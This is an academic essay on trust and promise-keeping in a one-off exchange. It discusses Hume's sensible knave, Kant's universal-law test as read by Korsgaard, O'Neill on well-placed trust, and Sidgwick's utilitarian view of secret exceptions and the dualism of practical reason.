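Gauthier, in *Artificial Virtues and the Sensible Knave* (1992), finds a problem in two of Hume's claims about promises. Hume says that an action can be a duty only if people have some motive for it besides the sense of duty, and that promise-keeping has no such motive. It follows that keeping a promise cannot be a duty, and that anyone who keeps one from a sense of duty does so by mistake. Gauthier then offers a more sympathetic reading, on which the natural obligation to keep promises, which comes from interest, is real, and the moral obligation may build on it. But this makes Hume's sensible knave a serious threat, because he has noticed that interest does not always require honesty. According to *Justice,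 Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013), Gauthier calls it an error to believe that we are morally obliged to be just where we have no self-interested reason. If he is right, Hume's theory undermines itself, since people who understood it would lose part of their reason for keeping their promises. *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (2014) reports Gauthier's suspicion that Hume saw this problem and tried to hide it.

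Baron (1982), in *Hume's Noble Lie*, had made a related charge, that people act justly because they are mistaken about the value of justice. Hume says that a single just act, such as repaying a loan to a "seditious bigot", can harm the public, although society needs the whole system of rules. People approve of each just act as though it were valuable in itself. On Baron's view, the system depends on people continuing to overrate these acts.

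One way to escape Gauthier's argument is to reject one of its premises. *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* notes that Cohon, Stephen Darwall and J. L. Mackie each think Hume must have quietly dropped or restricted one of his commitments. For example, if only natural virtues such as kindness need a motive besides duty, keeping a promise can be a duty without such a motive. But Hume must then explain what does make keeping a promise virtuous. Cruise, in *Hume's Justice and the Problem of the Missing Motive*, observes that Hume set out to identify the motive that makes just actions virtuous but never clearly named it.

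Baldwin (2004), in *Hume's knave and the interests of justice*, defends the original two-stage story and denies that the knave forces Hume to change it. The 2013 article objects that, as Baldwin admits, the motives he relies on are all reasons not to be unjust in public. They therefore do not help against a knave whom nobody sees, which is the kind of knave Hume's last argument is about.

Baier answered Gauthier more directly, saying that he had himself undermined the foundations of Hume's theory of justice by cutting it off from Hume's theory of human nature. Hume never supposed that people start as calculators of profit and then need an argument for honesty. A person with ordinary feelings hates secret dishonesty, and it is prudent to go on hating it, because people's true interest depends on what they value. In a passage quoted in *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013), she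 says there is no neutral "rational point of view" from which to judge between the knave's idea of self-interest and the honest person's. She concludes that Hume's reply is exactly what it should be.

Baier's reply shows that the honest person is neither confused nor acting against his own interest when he returns the money. But the knave can use it too, since his interest depends on his values in the same way. Dorsey points out that, on the usual reading of Hume, people have a reason to do something only if it is connected to their desires or passions, so it is hard to see what reason a knave has to keep his promises.

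Hume seems to claim more than Baier attributes to him, because he calls the knaves dupes, which implies that they have made a bad bargain. The 2013 article reads him as comparing pleasures and arguing that a life of modest wealth and cultivated tastes is both more pleasant and more secure than a life of fraud. It concludes that this argument fails, and that Hume knew it did but offered it because it is generally true and does society good. The evidence for what Hume knew is indirect, though he says in the same section that harmful truths will give way to "errors, which are salutary and advantageous". The article also notes that peace of mind matters only to someone who already has a conscience, whereas the knave asks why he should have one. Hume does ask what disposition a man would choose if he could shape his own, but his answer is about benevolence and friendship, which are pleasant in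 themselves.

Gerald Postema tried to show that the knave harms himself whatever he values. He argued that people need others to confirm their sense of who they are, and that a knave can never get this confirmation because he has to hide. The 2013 article replies that successful hypocrites do not lose their sense of who they are. Pigden thinks Hume's remark about ingenuous natures is close to a tautology, since it says little more than that people who care more about honesty than money will choose honesty. The remark has substance only because Hume believes that most people are like this, which is a claim about human psychology. If that claim is true, Hume has given most people a reason to keep faith, but he has not given the knave one.

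### Whom to trust, and on what grounds

Hume gives A two grounds for going first, each covering cases the other does not. The first is B's interest. A should ask whether B expects to keep dealing with her or her friends, whether they would learn of a betrayal, and whether he needs their good opinion. A shopkeeper on her own street passes this test more easily than a pedlar who is leaving town. A should be more careful when the stakes are unusually high, even with someone who has always been reliable, since his record on small deals shows only that small gains were not worth his reputation. Relying on B's interest is an external solution in Faulkner's sense.

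The second ground is character, which matters most in private one-off exchanges. Hume's model is Cleanthes, whose acquaintances are congratulating his new father-in-law. One says that everyone who deals with Cleanthes "is sure of fair and kind treatment", and another that people would admire him more if they knew him better. A can therefore learn about B's character from people who have dealt with him and from her own long acquaintance with him. But a sensible knave would have many of the same references, because he behaves well whenever people are likely to notice. References are more useful if they come from people whom B could have cheated safely, such as servants and debtors who did not understand their accounts.

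In Hume's view, A does not need a promise from a friend, since people invented promises for dealings in which affection moves neither side. In politics, by contrast, he thinks whoever designs a government should suppose every man a knave, although he considers this false as a description of people. Anderson explains that Hume thought party politics removes an ordinary check on selfishness. A man who cheats his neighbours faces their disapproval, but a man who cheats for his party wins its approval and does not care what his opponents think of him.

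## Kant: keeping faith as a demand of reason

Hume could give a knave no reason to be honest if the knave's own feelings did not rebel against treachery. Kant thought anyone who based duty on feeling would face this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, he objected that such a duty would bind tender-hearted people more tightly than cold ones, and that God could have made us approve of vice as we now approve of virtue. Kant had been drawn to theories like Hume's in the 1760s, but by the time he wrote the *Groundwork* he held that a command binding on everyone has to come from reason, which all rational beings share. If he is right, B owes A what he promised her, whatever he feels about her and whether or not anyone is watching.

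### Is it prudent, and is it right?

Kant's example is a man who needs money and knows he will never be able to repay it. Nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay by a certain date. Kant says we can ask both whether it is prudent to make this promise and whether it is right.

Kant sounds much like Hobbes and Hume on prudence. A man tempted to escape trouble with a false promise cannot foresee every consequence, and losing his credit may hurt him more than his present trouble does, so he might be wise to make a habit of promising only what he means to perform. But someone who keeps promises for this reason acts only from fear of the consequences, and Kant admits that breaking the habit "may often be very advantageous to me". He therefore accepts most of the facts that the Foole and the sensible knave rely on, but his argument does not depend on how patient B is or how fast gossip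 travels.

Kant also doubts that prudence can strictly command anything, because people do not know what would make them happy. Riches may bring envy and anxiety, and a long life may be a long misery. His 1793 essay on theory and practice describes a trustee holding property whose owner has died. The heirs know nothing about it and never will. They are rich and hard-hearted, while the trustee's own family is destitute. Spending the money quickly would arouse suspicion, and spending it slowly would prolong his family's suffering, so even the selfish calculation is unclear. Yet a child of eight or nine, Kant says, could tell him that keeping the property is wrong.

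When we reason about how to get what we want, we arrive at what Kant calls hypothetical imperatives, which have the form "if you want this, do that". Backward induction in the standard exchange uses reason only in this way, taking as given that B wants more money and working out how he can get it. Kant thinks reason must also judge a person's maxim, the principle on which they act. He holds that a principle can justify one rational being's action only if it could serve for all rational beings. The command to act only on such principles is a categorical imperative, which holds whatever a person wants. So B can be very good at getting money and still fail to act rationally.

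### False promises as a universal law

Kant concludes from this that you should act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to become a universal law. The borrower's maxim is that when he needs money, he will promise to repay it although he knows he cannot. To test it, Kant asks him to imagine it as a law of nature, so that everyone in difficulty does the same. Nobody would then believe such promises. People "would ridicule all such statements as vain pretences", and the borrower would get no loan.

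In the standard exchange, suppose that B promises to return 15 but intends to keep all 30. If every trustee did this and everyone knew it, A would keep her 10 and B would also have 10. His plan to keep the 30 therefore works only if trustees usually keep their word.

Kant asks whether B could will that everyone had the permission he is giving himself. He is not predicting that B's betrayal will turn everyone else into a cheat. Hobbes and Hume, by contrast, warn B about what other people will do to him afterwards. Kant observes that when we do wrong, we do not want our maxim to become a law. We want the opposite rule to stay in force and make an exception for ourselves, "just for this time only". This is very close to Hume's description of the sensible knave.

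The borrower lies from the start, whereas B may promise sincerely and change his mind once he has the money. An example in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) fits B's case better. A man whose maxim is to increase his wealth by every safe means holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. Kant asks whether everyone might deny a deposit that nobody can prove, and answers that such a law would destroy itself, because there would be no more deposits. The man faces no risk of discovery, so Kant's answer applies to the private one-off exchange.

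### The lender as a person

Kant's second version of the categorical imperative requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. We may use people as means, as A and B do when each uses the other to gain 5 and both end with 15, but not in a way that disregards their own purposes. A lender deceived by a false promise, Kant says, "cannot possibly assent to my mode of acting towards him".

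The lender agreed to a loan when he handed over the money, but the borrower was taking a gift without asking for one. If the lender had known this, he might still have given the money out of pity, but the false promise took that decision away from him.

The argument applies directly if B promises falsely. Its implications are less clear if B promised nothing and A sent him her 10 as a gamble, knowing that he might keep everything, because she could then be said to have accepted the risk. B may still have done something wrong, especially if he let her believe that he would share, but Kant's example does not settle the case.

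In a short essay of 1797, written against the French writer Benjamin Constant, Kant argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is hiding in the house. Part of his reason was that a lie weakens people's trust in declarations generally, and that all rights based on contracts depend on that trust. Few readers have accepted this conclusion, though many of those who reject it accept what he says about the borrower.

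### Is there really a contradiction?

G. W. F. Hegel, in his *Philosophy of Right* (1821), called the appeal to duty for duty's sake an "empty formalism". He argued that a contradiction must contradict something. Theft contradicts a prior decision that there should be property, but a world without property does not contradict itself, any more than a world without some particular nation or family does. Kant's test therefore relies on a conclusion reached on other grounds, and Hegel thought that without one it could justify any wrong. His examples were property and life, but the objection also applies to promises, because a world in which nobody makes them is conceivable, even if it might be poor and lonely. In an earlier essay he had made the same complaint about Kant's example of the deposit.

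Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, replies that the contradiction lies in the borrower's will, not in the world without promises. He plans to get money by making a false promise, while also willing a world in which such a promise would not get him any. Kant does not have to assume that everybody wants there to be promises, only that the borrower does, since his plan depends on them.

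Korsgaard calls this a practical contradiction and prefers this reading to two others. On one, the universal law is impossible in something like the way a logical contradiction is, because people would be making promises in a world without promises. On the other, the law conflicts with the natural purpose of promising, which is to create trust. All three give nearly the same result for promises, and she thinks Kant may not have noticed the difference. Her reading has the advantage of using the kind of contradiction Kant finds in someone who wills an end but refuses the necessary means. It also lets her answer F. H. Bradley, who joked that helping the poor would fail the test too, since if everyone did it, no poor would be left to help. A person who helps the poor wants them to stop being poor, so universal help would achieve the helper's purpose.

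John Stuart Mill complained that Kant never finds a contradiction and shows only that nobody would like the results of universal wrongdoing. Korsgaard answers that if we define a rational person as someone who avoids bad results for everybody, we assume the link between reason and morality that Kant was trying to prove. On her reading, Kant's argument assumes only that the borrower wants to get the loan, which he already does.

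She admits that the test works best for actions that depend on a shared practice, like promising. It has more trouble with violence, because killing still works however many people do it. The test can show that murdering a rival for a job defeats itself, since the murderer would be in danger from the next candidate, but it cannot show the same of killing for revenge, when the killer wants nothing further. Kant's formula about treating people as ends handles such cases more easily.

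Wrongs that people could commit only rarely pose a more serious difficulty for trust. Suppose that trustees everywhere keep a deposit only when the owner has died without leaving a record, and that this happens to one deposit in a hundred. Depositors who knew this would probably go on making deposits. Similarly, if every B betrayed one A in a hundred, A could expect 14.85 from sending her money, still far better than 10. A maxim of cheating on the rare safe occasion can apparently become universal without defeating itself. Derek Parfit called this the rarity objection. Kant's answer, that such deposits would disappear, works only where people can tell beforehand that a deposit will be impossible to prove. Otherwise his argument about the lender is better, since the one unlucky A in a hundred still did not agree to what B did.

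Even if Kant's test finds the right maxims, the knave can ask why he should care about it. Korsgaard says that cheating is not itself contradictory. In her view, the test shows how to work out what duty requires, and Kant's argument that a rational being has to obey comes later in the *Groundwork*, where he claims that a free will must act on a law it gives itself. Many philosophers have found that argument unconvincing, and three years later Kant treated the moral law as a "fact of reason" needing no such proof. In the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says everybody understands that they ought to keep their promises but nobody can prove it, just as a geometer cannot prove by inference that a triangle needs three lines. Martin Hollis later looked for a reason to keep faith in the good of a group whose members depend on one another.

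Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, compares Kantians and Hegelians to heavyweight boxers who trade blows without a knockout. On the narrower question of promises, Korsgaard seems to have the stronger case. The knave needs other people to keep a rule that he breaks, and he cannot offer them his reason as one they could all act on. Whether this makes him irrational or only unfair depends on whether reasons must be shareable in the way Kant thought, and a knave who denies that they must be will not be persuaded by this test.

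### What the truster can know

Kant addresses his argument to B and says much less about A. He holds that B always has a decisive reason to keep faith, but he does not conclude that A can safely send money to any rational person. He thinks that human beings are only imperfectly rational, and that the moral law comes to them as a command because they can disobey it.

Kant also thinks that A cannot see B's motives. In the *Groundwork*, he says that we cannot establish with certainty from experience a single case in which someone acted purely from duty. Even when we examine ourselves strictly, we may find only what we would like to find, and behind our good deeds we keep coming upon "the dear self". His example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. This is right, but where trade is brisk it is also profitable, so his conduct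 does not show that he is honest.

The child does not need to know the shopkeeper's motive, because the shopkeeper's interest is enough to keep the price fair. But in a private one-off exchange, A needs to know B's motive, and she can learn little about it from his fair dealing in a busy market. Experimenters can count how often people keep their promises to strangers, but on Kant's view they cannot learn from the counts why people keep them.

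### Confidence and reserve between friends

Kant says in the *Groundwork* that sincerity in friendship would be everyone's duty even if there had never yet been a sincere friend. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he explains why people want such a friend and why they have trouble finding one. People feel a strong need to reveal themselves to others, even when they gain nothing by it. But they fear what others may do with the information, so they keep a good part of their judgments to themselves, especially those about other people. A man may have opinions about his associates, the government or religion that he does not dare to voice. If he finds someone intelligent who shares his general outlook and will not misuse what he says, he is no longer alone with his thoughts as if in a prison.

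Kant defines moral friendship as the complete confidence of two people in revealing their private thoughts and feelings to each other, as far as their respect for each other allows. A friend must not pass on a secret without permission, even to a third person he considers reliable. Kant compares such friendships to black swans, which are rare but do exist. He also warns friends against putting each other's help to the test. A friend who accepts a favour becomes indebted to the other and may lose some of the other's respect, so each should hope to spare the other his burdens.

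Kant is more cautious in his lectures on ethics, which survive in students' notes. There he describes an ideal in which each friend looks after the other's happiness and relies on the other to look after his own. This is the standard exchange with happiness as the stake, since a person who cares for others while nobody cares for him ends up with nothing. Kant thinks no actual friendship reaches the ideal. He advises people to behave towards a friend so that no harm would follow if the friend became an enemy, and adds that a hot-headed friend might send you to the gallows in a fit of anger and beg your pardon once he had calmed down.

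Complete confidence is hard to reconcile with this advice. Perhaps Kant means that we may be open about our thoughts but should be careful about facts that could ruin us. Even so, he judges friends by their conduct over time and by the danger of misplacing trust in them. For him, deciding whether to trust is mostly a matter of judgment and caution, whereas honoring trust is a strict duty.

### Assurance and the court

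Strangers have to deal with one another before they can become friends, and the *Doctrine of Right* relies on law to govern their dealings. Kant holds that people need secure possession of things in order to use them, which, as Korsgaard notes, is close to Mill's argument that no other good is worth much without security. But he also says that I have no obligation to leave your belongings alone unless you assure me that you will leave mine alone, and that I need not wait to learn from bitter experience what you are like. My will alone cannot oblige you, and your word gives me no security, so we need a public authority that can bind everyone equally. Until we have one, we own things only provisionally.

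This is close to Hobbes. Both think nobody has to leave themselves open to harm by keeping rules of property that others ignore, and both want a power that can compel everyone. Kant also thinks coercion is compatible with freedom, because a court that forces B to pay removes an obstacle B has put in the way of A's freedom. Like Hobbes, he denies that subjects have a right to rebel.

Hobbes and Kant disagree about why a power to enforce covenants is needed and what it creates. Hobbes appeals to the danger of violent death. Kant argues that even perfectly good-natured people would need a court, because without one each has the right to do what seems right to them, and they will disagree about what that is. Hobbes thinks it is prudent to leave the state of nature, while Kant thinks it is a duty that people may compel each other to fulfil. Hobbes also thinks there is no injustice before there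 is a power to enforce covenants, whereas Kant thinks there are already rights, though insecure ones. Kant was appalled by Hobbes's claim that a sovereign cannot wrong his subjects, but he had no complete answer to the question of who restrains the enforcer. In a 1784 essay, he says that human beings need a master, and that the master will also be a human being who needs one.

A court can make B hand over the 15, but Kant thinks B has a duty to do so even without one. He says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that keeping a promise is a duty people can be forced to perform, and that someone who keeps a promise when nobody can force him gives proof of virtue. For Hobbes, the court gives B his reason to pay, whereas for Kant, B already has a reason and the court assures A that B will act on it.

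### War, peace and a people of devils

States have no court above them, so trust between them is harder to secure. Kant wrote *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) in the form of a treaty, and its sixth preliminary article forbids acts of war that would make "mutual confidence" impossible in the peace that follows. His examples are the use of assassins and poisoners, breach of a capitulation (the terms on which a garrison surrenders) and the incitement of treason in the enemy's state. He argues that some trust in the enemy's way of thinking has to survive even during a war, because otherwise the two sides could not make peace and the war would become one of extermination.

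In a related example from the *Doctrine of Right*, a commander who breaks the terms of a surrender cannot complain if his enemy later does the same to him. In that sense the two do each other no wrong. But Kant says that both do wrong in the highest degree, because they take away all validity from the idea of right and hand everything over to violence. So a cheat may forfeit his own claim to fair treatment without giving his victim permission to cheat. A may refuse to deal with B again, but B's treachery does not entitle A to lie to him.

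Later in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant says that even a people of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, provided they were intelligent. They all need general laws to survive, but each, like a sensible knave, is secretly inclined to exempt himself. If they arrange their constitution so that their selfish aims check one another, they will behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. Kant comes closest to Hobbes here, since he does not think good government requires good people. He even thinks that a good constitution will improve people's morals, rather than the other way round.

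Kant thinks that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, provided they were intelligent, but his solution covers only their public conduct. An intelligent devil would be a good citizen without being a good person, and someone who trusts another person in a private one-off exchange needs that person to be good.

### Placing trust well

For Kant, A can rely on courts where they can reach, and must rely on her own judgment where they cannot. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has done most to develop the part about A's judgment. In the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*, she says she began working on Kant at Harvard partly out of "anxiety and revulsion" at models of rational choice. Like Kant, she separates the roles of the two parties. B has a duty to be honest and reliable, and A has the practical task of deciding whom to trust, and about what.

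O'Neill's best-known statement on trust is her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. In the extracts published as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, she starts from Confucius's saying that a ruler who cannot keep weapons, food and trust should give up weapons first and food next. People then spoke of a crisis of trust in public life, and many hoped to restore trust with audits, targets and greater openness. O'Neill objected that targets can distract professionals from the work they were trusted to do, and that a flood of information does not help people who cannot check it. She thought deception damaged trust more than secrecy did. In Reisz's interview *Onora O'Neill* (2020), she suggested that the crisis might lie mostly in what people tell pollsters, since those who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations and are cross about delays.

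She states the aim more exactly in *Questioning Trust* (2020), where she argues that trust is valuable only when people direct it at those who are trustworthy. To see why, suppose that in the standard exchange a hundred As each face a different B, and that sixty of the Bs will return the money. If a campaign persuades every A to send her 10, the As end up with 900 between them, less than the 1,000 they started with, while the forty cheats profit. If the As can pick out the sixty honest Bs and send money only to them, they finish with 1,300.

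Good judgment also has to be specific. In a 2013 talk, O'Neill said that she might trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus, and that a talkative friend can be relied on to keep a conversation going but perhaps not to keep a secret. Asking whether people trust teachers or friends in general misses these differences. O'Neill's *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019) argues that consumer rankings are evidence of trustworthiness only if a representative sample of customers has judged a standardised product. People give better evidence when they make themselves vulnerable in turn. A shop that takes back any purchase without asking questions, for example, gives its customers a reason to believe what it says about its goods.

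O'Neill's latest book on the subject, *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication* (2021), applies this to what people say to each other. Aytac (2023), in *Rethinking the ethics of digital communication*, reports that she holds that communication has to be accessible, intelligible and open to assessment by its recipients. B therefore has a duty beyond not lying. If he wants A's trust, he should speak so that she can check whether he deserves it. O'Neill's standard of honesty is nearly as strict as Kant's. She quotes a German poem that tells people always to practise loyalty and honesty, and remarks that it would hardly do to change "always" to "sometimes". But she allows that a comparably weighty duty may limit truth-telling, which leaves room to lie to the murderer at the door.

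The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is well-grounded, because the trustee really is trustworthy, from trust that is justified, even if the trustee turns out to be a cheat. O'Neill wants people's trust to be well-grounded, but A can at most make sure that hers is justified, by looking at B's record, his competence and what he has put at risk. In a private one-off exchange with a stranger, she may find no such evidence. O'Neill's advice does not oblige her to trust him, and she does B no wrong if she keeps her 10.

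## Sidgwick: duty and self-interest as rival demands of reason

Kant thought that reason forbids B to keep the 30, while Hobbes thought that reason requires B to do whatever serves him best in the long run. Henry Sidgwick, who taught moral philosophy at Cambridge, concluded that each was right about part of what reason requires. He published *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874 and revised it for the rest of his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) calls the book in many ways the high point of classical utilitarianism, the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and Mill that judges conduct by the happiness it produces.

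Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907), sorts the ways people decide what to do into three methods. An egoist asks what will bring him the most happiness over his whole life. A utilitarian asks what will bring the most happiness to everyone affected. An intuitionist follows rules, such as telling the truth, that he thinks he can recognize as right without working out the consequences. Most people mix all three without noticing. B might return A's 15 because he expects honesty to make him happier in the long run, because it does the most good, or because he promised. Sidgwick wanted to know which of these reasons was sufficient on its own.

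### Are promises binding in themselves?

Sidgwick thought that if common morality contained an axiom, it would be the rule about keeping promises, because moralists had been more confident about that rule than about almost any other. He required an axiom to be clear and precise, remain self-evident after careful reflection, be consistent with other truths, and be accepted by competent judges.

Some qualifications do not weaken the rule. The person who received the promise can release the promiser. A promise to do wrong has no force, since otherwise, as Sidgwick notes, people could escape any duty by promising not to do it. Conscientious people disagree about other cases. In one, a seller's false statement was only part of why the buyer promised to pay. In another, the seller said nothing false but kept quiet about a defect, which the law often allows. A promise may also become pointless after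 the only person who could cancel it has died.

Sidgwick also considers a promise to do something that the promiser now believes will injure the friend he made it to, though the friend still insists on it. Nobody thinks the promiser should hand over poison because the friend is convinced it is wholesome. But if the promiser may overrule the friend there, it is hard to say when he must defer to the friend's judgment. People also hesitate to say that a foolish promise must be kept when keeping it would hurt the promiser far more than it would help anyone else. Sidgwick concludes that the confidence with which people say unreservedly that promises must be kept is "due to inadvertence".

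None of these doubts applies to B if he promised to return 15. Sidgwick lists the conditions under which everyone agrees that a promise binds, and B's promise meets them. A did not trick or force him, both understood the promise in the same way, nothing has changed since, and he gives up 15 while she gains 15. Sidgwick still asks why the promise binds, and he thinks a rule with so many uncertain exceptions must depend on some deeper principle that explains them.

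W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that a promise always creates a duty, even in the exceptional cases, but that a more urgent duty can outweigh it. Someone who misses an appointment with a friend to help accident victims still owes the friend something, perhaps an apology. This fits the way people feel about promises they have had to break. But Ross left people to weigh each conflict by judgment, while Sidgwick wanted a principle for doing so.

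### What the rule is for

If a man says he intends to give up alcohol for a year and drinks a week later, he looks inconsistent. If he had pledged to give it up, people would call him untrustworthy. Sidgwick infers that good faith means meeting the expectations we have intentionally raised in others, rather than making our actions match our words. He also observes that people condemn breaking a promise much more strongly when someone has acted on the promise, as A has once she sends her 10.

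Utilitarians can explain this. Sidgwick holds that any disappointed expectation is an evil, and a greater one when the person felt secure, because it weakens her reliance on other people generally. It has the same effect on everyone who hears of it and would have expected the same. People gain so much from being able to rely on each other's conduct that there is "scarcely any advantage that can counterbalance the harm" of breaking a definite engagement. Utilitarians can also explain the exceptions. For example, if promises obtained by force were reliably kept, people would have more reason to use force.

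This account covers the case Kant's example did not settle, in which B promised nothing and A sent her money anyway. Expectations may rest on a definite agreement, a vague understanding, or what an average person would expect from experience. B's obligation is strongest when there is a definite agreement and weakest when there is only the average person's expectation. If A thought of the money as a gamble, he had little expectation for B to disappoint.

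The utilitarian case has a gap, however. In the standard exchange, B's betrayal destroys no money. It probably still reduces happiness, because A is hurt and because a second 15 usually matters less to B than her only 15 matters to A. But if she is rich and he is poor, he may get more good out of the money than she would. The strongest remaining reason to pay her is the effect on later dealings, since each exchange that someone refuses out of distrust loses 10. If nobody else will learn what B did, only A's later dealings are affected, and if he can pass off the loss as bad luck, there may be no effect at all.

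### Exceptions that have to stay secret

Sidgwick followed this reasoning further than most utilitarians cared to. Some exceptions to a rule are open to everyone. A voter may think it right to lie when someone asks how he voted in a secret ballot, and he can accept everybody doing the same, because general distrust of such answers helps keep the ballot secret. Other acts are harmless only while they are rare. An army marching over a bridge may break it, but that is no reason for a single traveller to stay off.

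Kant's test seems to forbid acts of this second kind, since the person could not want everyone to do them. Sidgwick replies that the maxim may include the belief that few people will act likewise. He gives the example of celibacy, which would end the human race if everybody chose it, yet people regard it as permissible because they know most others will marry. Sidgwick's reply anticipates the rarity objection that Parfit raised against Kant.

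But he thought lying was different from celibacy. People go on wanting to marry even when everyone agrees that they need not, whereas their aversion to lying depends on believing that it is wrong, and would fade if they all agreed that occasional lies were acceptable. So in a community of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could excuse a lie by saying that others would go on telling the truth. In actual societies, where most people are honest for other reasons, that excuse might hold, but Sidgwick thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that it did.

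Sidgwick still concluded that an act may be right if the agent can keep it secret, even if it would be wrong to do openly. He knew that most people reject this view, and he thought it useful that they do, because social disapproval cannot restrain wrongdoing that nobody hears about and concealment damages the agent's habits of truthfulness. He therefore wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that this view "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

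Even a small chance of exposure can cancel the good done by a secret breach of trust. Suppose that B and other trustees are poor, so that each unit of money does 1.5 times as much good in their hands as in A's. If B keeps A's 15 units of money, A loses 15 units of good and B gains 22.5, a net gain of 7.5 if we ignore A's feelings. An honoured exchange produces 12.5 units of good on the same scale, 5 for the truster and 7.5 for the trustee. If exposure would lead people to call off ten such exchanges, the loss would be 125, so a 6 per cent chance of exposure gives an expected loss of 7.5, which cancels the gain.

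Bernard Williams called this doctrine "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The name suggests an elite who manage other people through a morality they do not believe themselves. In *The point of view of the universe* (reprinted 2009), Williams also found a division within each person, because someone who justifies his honesty from an impartial standpoint has to step back from the dispositions that make him who he is and treat them as useful devices. A B who thinks of his honesty in this way can always ask whether he should set it aside on this occasion.

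*Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, defends Sidgwick's view that some acts can be right only if done in secret. They acknowledge that this view conflicts with a long line of moral philosophers, from Kant to John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. But they argue that if consequences determine whether an act is right, as consequentialism holds, then an act that has worse consequences when done openly than in secret can be right only in secret. They add that this explains how we can reasonably accept consequentialism while still disapproving of some of its implications.

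Their inference seems sound, given the premise, but it does not remove the difficulty for A. If she knows that some trustees hold Sidgwick's doctrine, she cannot find out who they are by asking, because the doctrine requires them to deny it. She then has to discount everyone's assurances, including those of people who would never betray her. If she has never heard of the doctrine, she goes on trusting, and a secret utilitarian will treat her honestly in nearly every dealing, though perhaps not in the private one-off exchange. If he breaks faith there, he does so for the general good, unlike the sensible knave, but A still loses her 10.

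### Good faith between states

A trustee who breaks faith in secret relies on the honesty of others, whereas governments often worry that the other side will not keep its word. In *Public Morality*, an essay in his 1898 collection *Practical Ethics*, Sidgwick holds that states, like individuals, may pursue their own interests only in ways compatible with the good of the wider human community. But what a state owes another depends on whether it can reasonably expect the other to reciprocate. Urgent necessity or the other side's earlier misconduct may justify deception in diplomacy, and a treaty imposed by force may be only conditionally valid. Sidgwick regards these as applications of ordinary morality to unusual circumstances, not as exemptions for governments.

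Suppose that two states agree to withdraw their troops from a border, one a month before the other. The state that moves first is in A's position, and it has no duty to withdraw if it has good reason to think that the other will keep its troops there. Hobbes said much the same about A. Once the first state has withdrawn, the second has received what it was promised and can no longer use the excuse that it expected bad faith.

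But each government judges for itself what it can reasonably expect, and one that wants to escape a treaty can usually find some past offence to cite. Kant was stricter, since he did not think an enemy's treachery gives anyone permission to lie. There are utilitarian reasons both for and against enforcing treaties imposed by force. Enforcing them rewards conquest, but if the losers could drop the terms whenever they liked, a victor would have less reason to stop fighting.

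### Does keeping faith always pay?

An egoist in B's place will accept all this as an account of what morality requires, but will ask why he should do it. Sidgwick answers by examining what Bentham called sanctions, the pleasures and pains that follow from obeying or breaking moral rules.

Sidgwick first considers the law. He accepts that open crime is nearly always imprudent in a well-ordered society, but thinks there will always be secret crimes with so little risk of discovery that a sober calculation favours them.

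Other people's opinion covers more cases. Sidgwick expects a rational egoist to be "strict and punctual" in keeping his engagements, to win people's confidence. But he needs only to appear useful to others, and this gives him no reason to avoid harming them in secret. He also has more reason to be good to the rich and powerful than to people who cannot retaliate. Sidgwick adds that trades and professions tend to develop looser codes of their own. Tradesmen excuse some forms of fraud, and advocates excuse some forms of untruth. If a man keeps to the stricter rule, his colleagues may think him eccentric. So A cannot assume that the people whose opinion B cares about would mind if he cheated her.

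That leaves conscience, which Hume had relied on. Sidgwick points to soldiers and persecuted believers who went to painful deaths they could have avoided with little loss of reputation. To show that dying was in their interest, we would have to say that remorse would have made the rest of their lives worthless. He thinks this may be true of a few people with very refined moral feelings, but that most people feel other pleasures and pains far more keenly than moral ones.

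Plato had argued that the just man is happier because reason governs his passions. Sidgwick replies that a careful egoist also governs his passions, to serve his own interest. The egoist cannot reconcile duty with self-interest by training himself to be honest, either. He may form strong habits, but when virtue demands an extreme sacrifice he can always "deliberate afresh". As long as he thinks his own interest is the reasonable end, he will see that the sacrifice is imprudent. Gauthier later tried to show that a disposition to keep one's word can be rational even then.

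Duty and interest therefore coincide in most cases, but Sidgwick thinks it improbable that they always do. They might always coincide in a utopia where everyone agreed about morality and the law caught every offender. Sidgwick says that a utilitarian who sees this will want to improve laws, public opinion and moral education until honesty is clearly prudent for everyone, but such reforms do not help B, who has A's money now.

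### The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick could not dismiss either duty or self-interest as a mere feeling. Two principles seemed to him as certain as the axioms of mathematics, though the duty to keep promises did not. One is that I ought not to prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later, because the date of an experience makes no difference to its importance. The other is that I ought not to prefer my own smaller good to the greater good of someone else, because no one person's good matters more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe".

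The first of these principles only tells me to give equal weight to all parts of my life, so it does not yet contradict the second. The conflict comes from a further claim, which Sidgwick also accepted, that it is irrational for me to sacrifice my own happiness on the whole to any other end. Sidgwick could answer an egoist who says that his own happiness is part of the good of the universe, because that egoist must admit that other people's happiness is part of it too. But an egoist can instead claim only that his happiness is the right end for him. Sidgwick saw no way to prove this egoist wrong, because the difference between one person and another is "real and fundamental", and each of us is concerned with the quality of our own existence in a way that we are not concerned with anyone else's.

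Suppose that B can betray A safely and that his conscience will not trouble him much. Self-interest requires him to keep the 30, since he will be happier with 30 than with 15. Benevolence requires him to return 15 if, as is usual, her loss and shaken trust outweigh his gain. Sidgwick holds that both requirements come from reason and that neither outranks the other.

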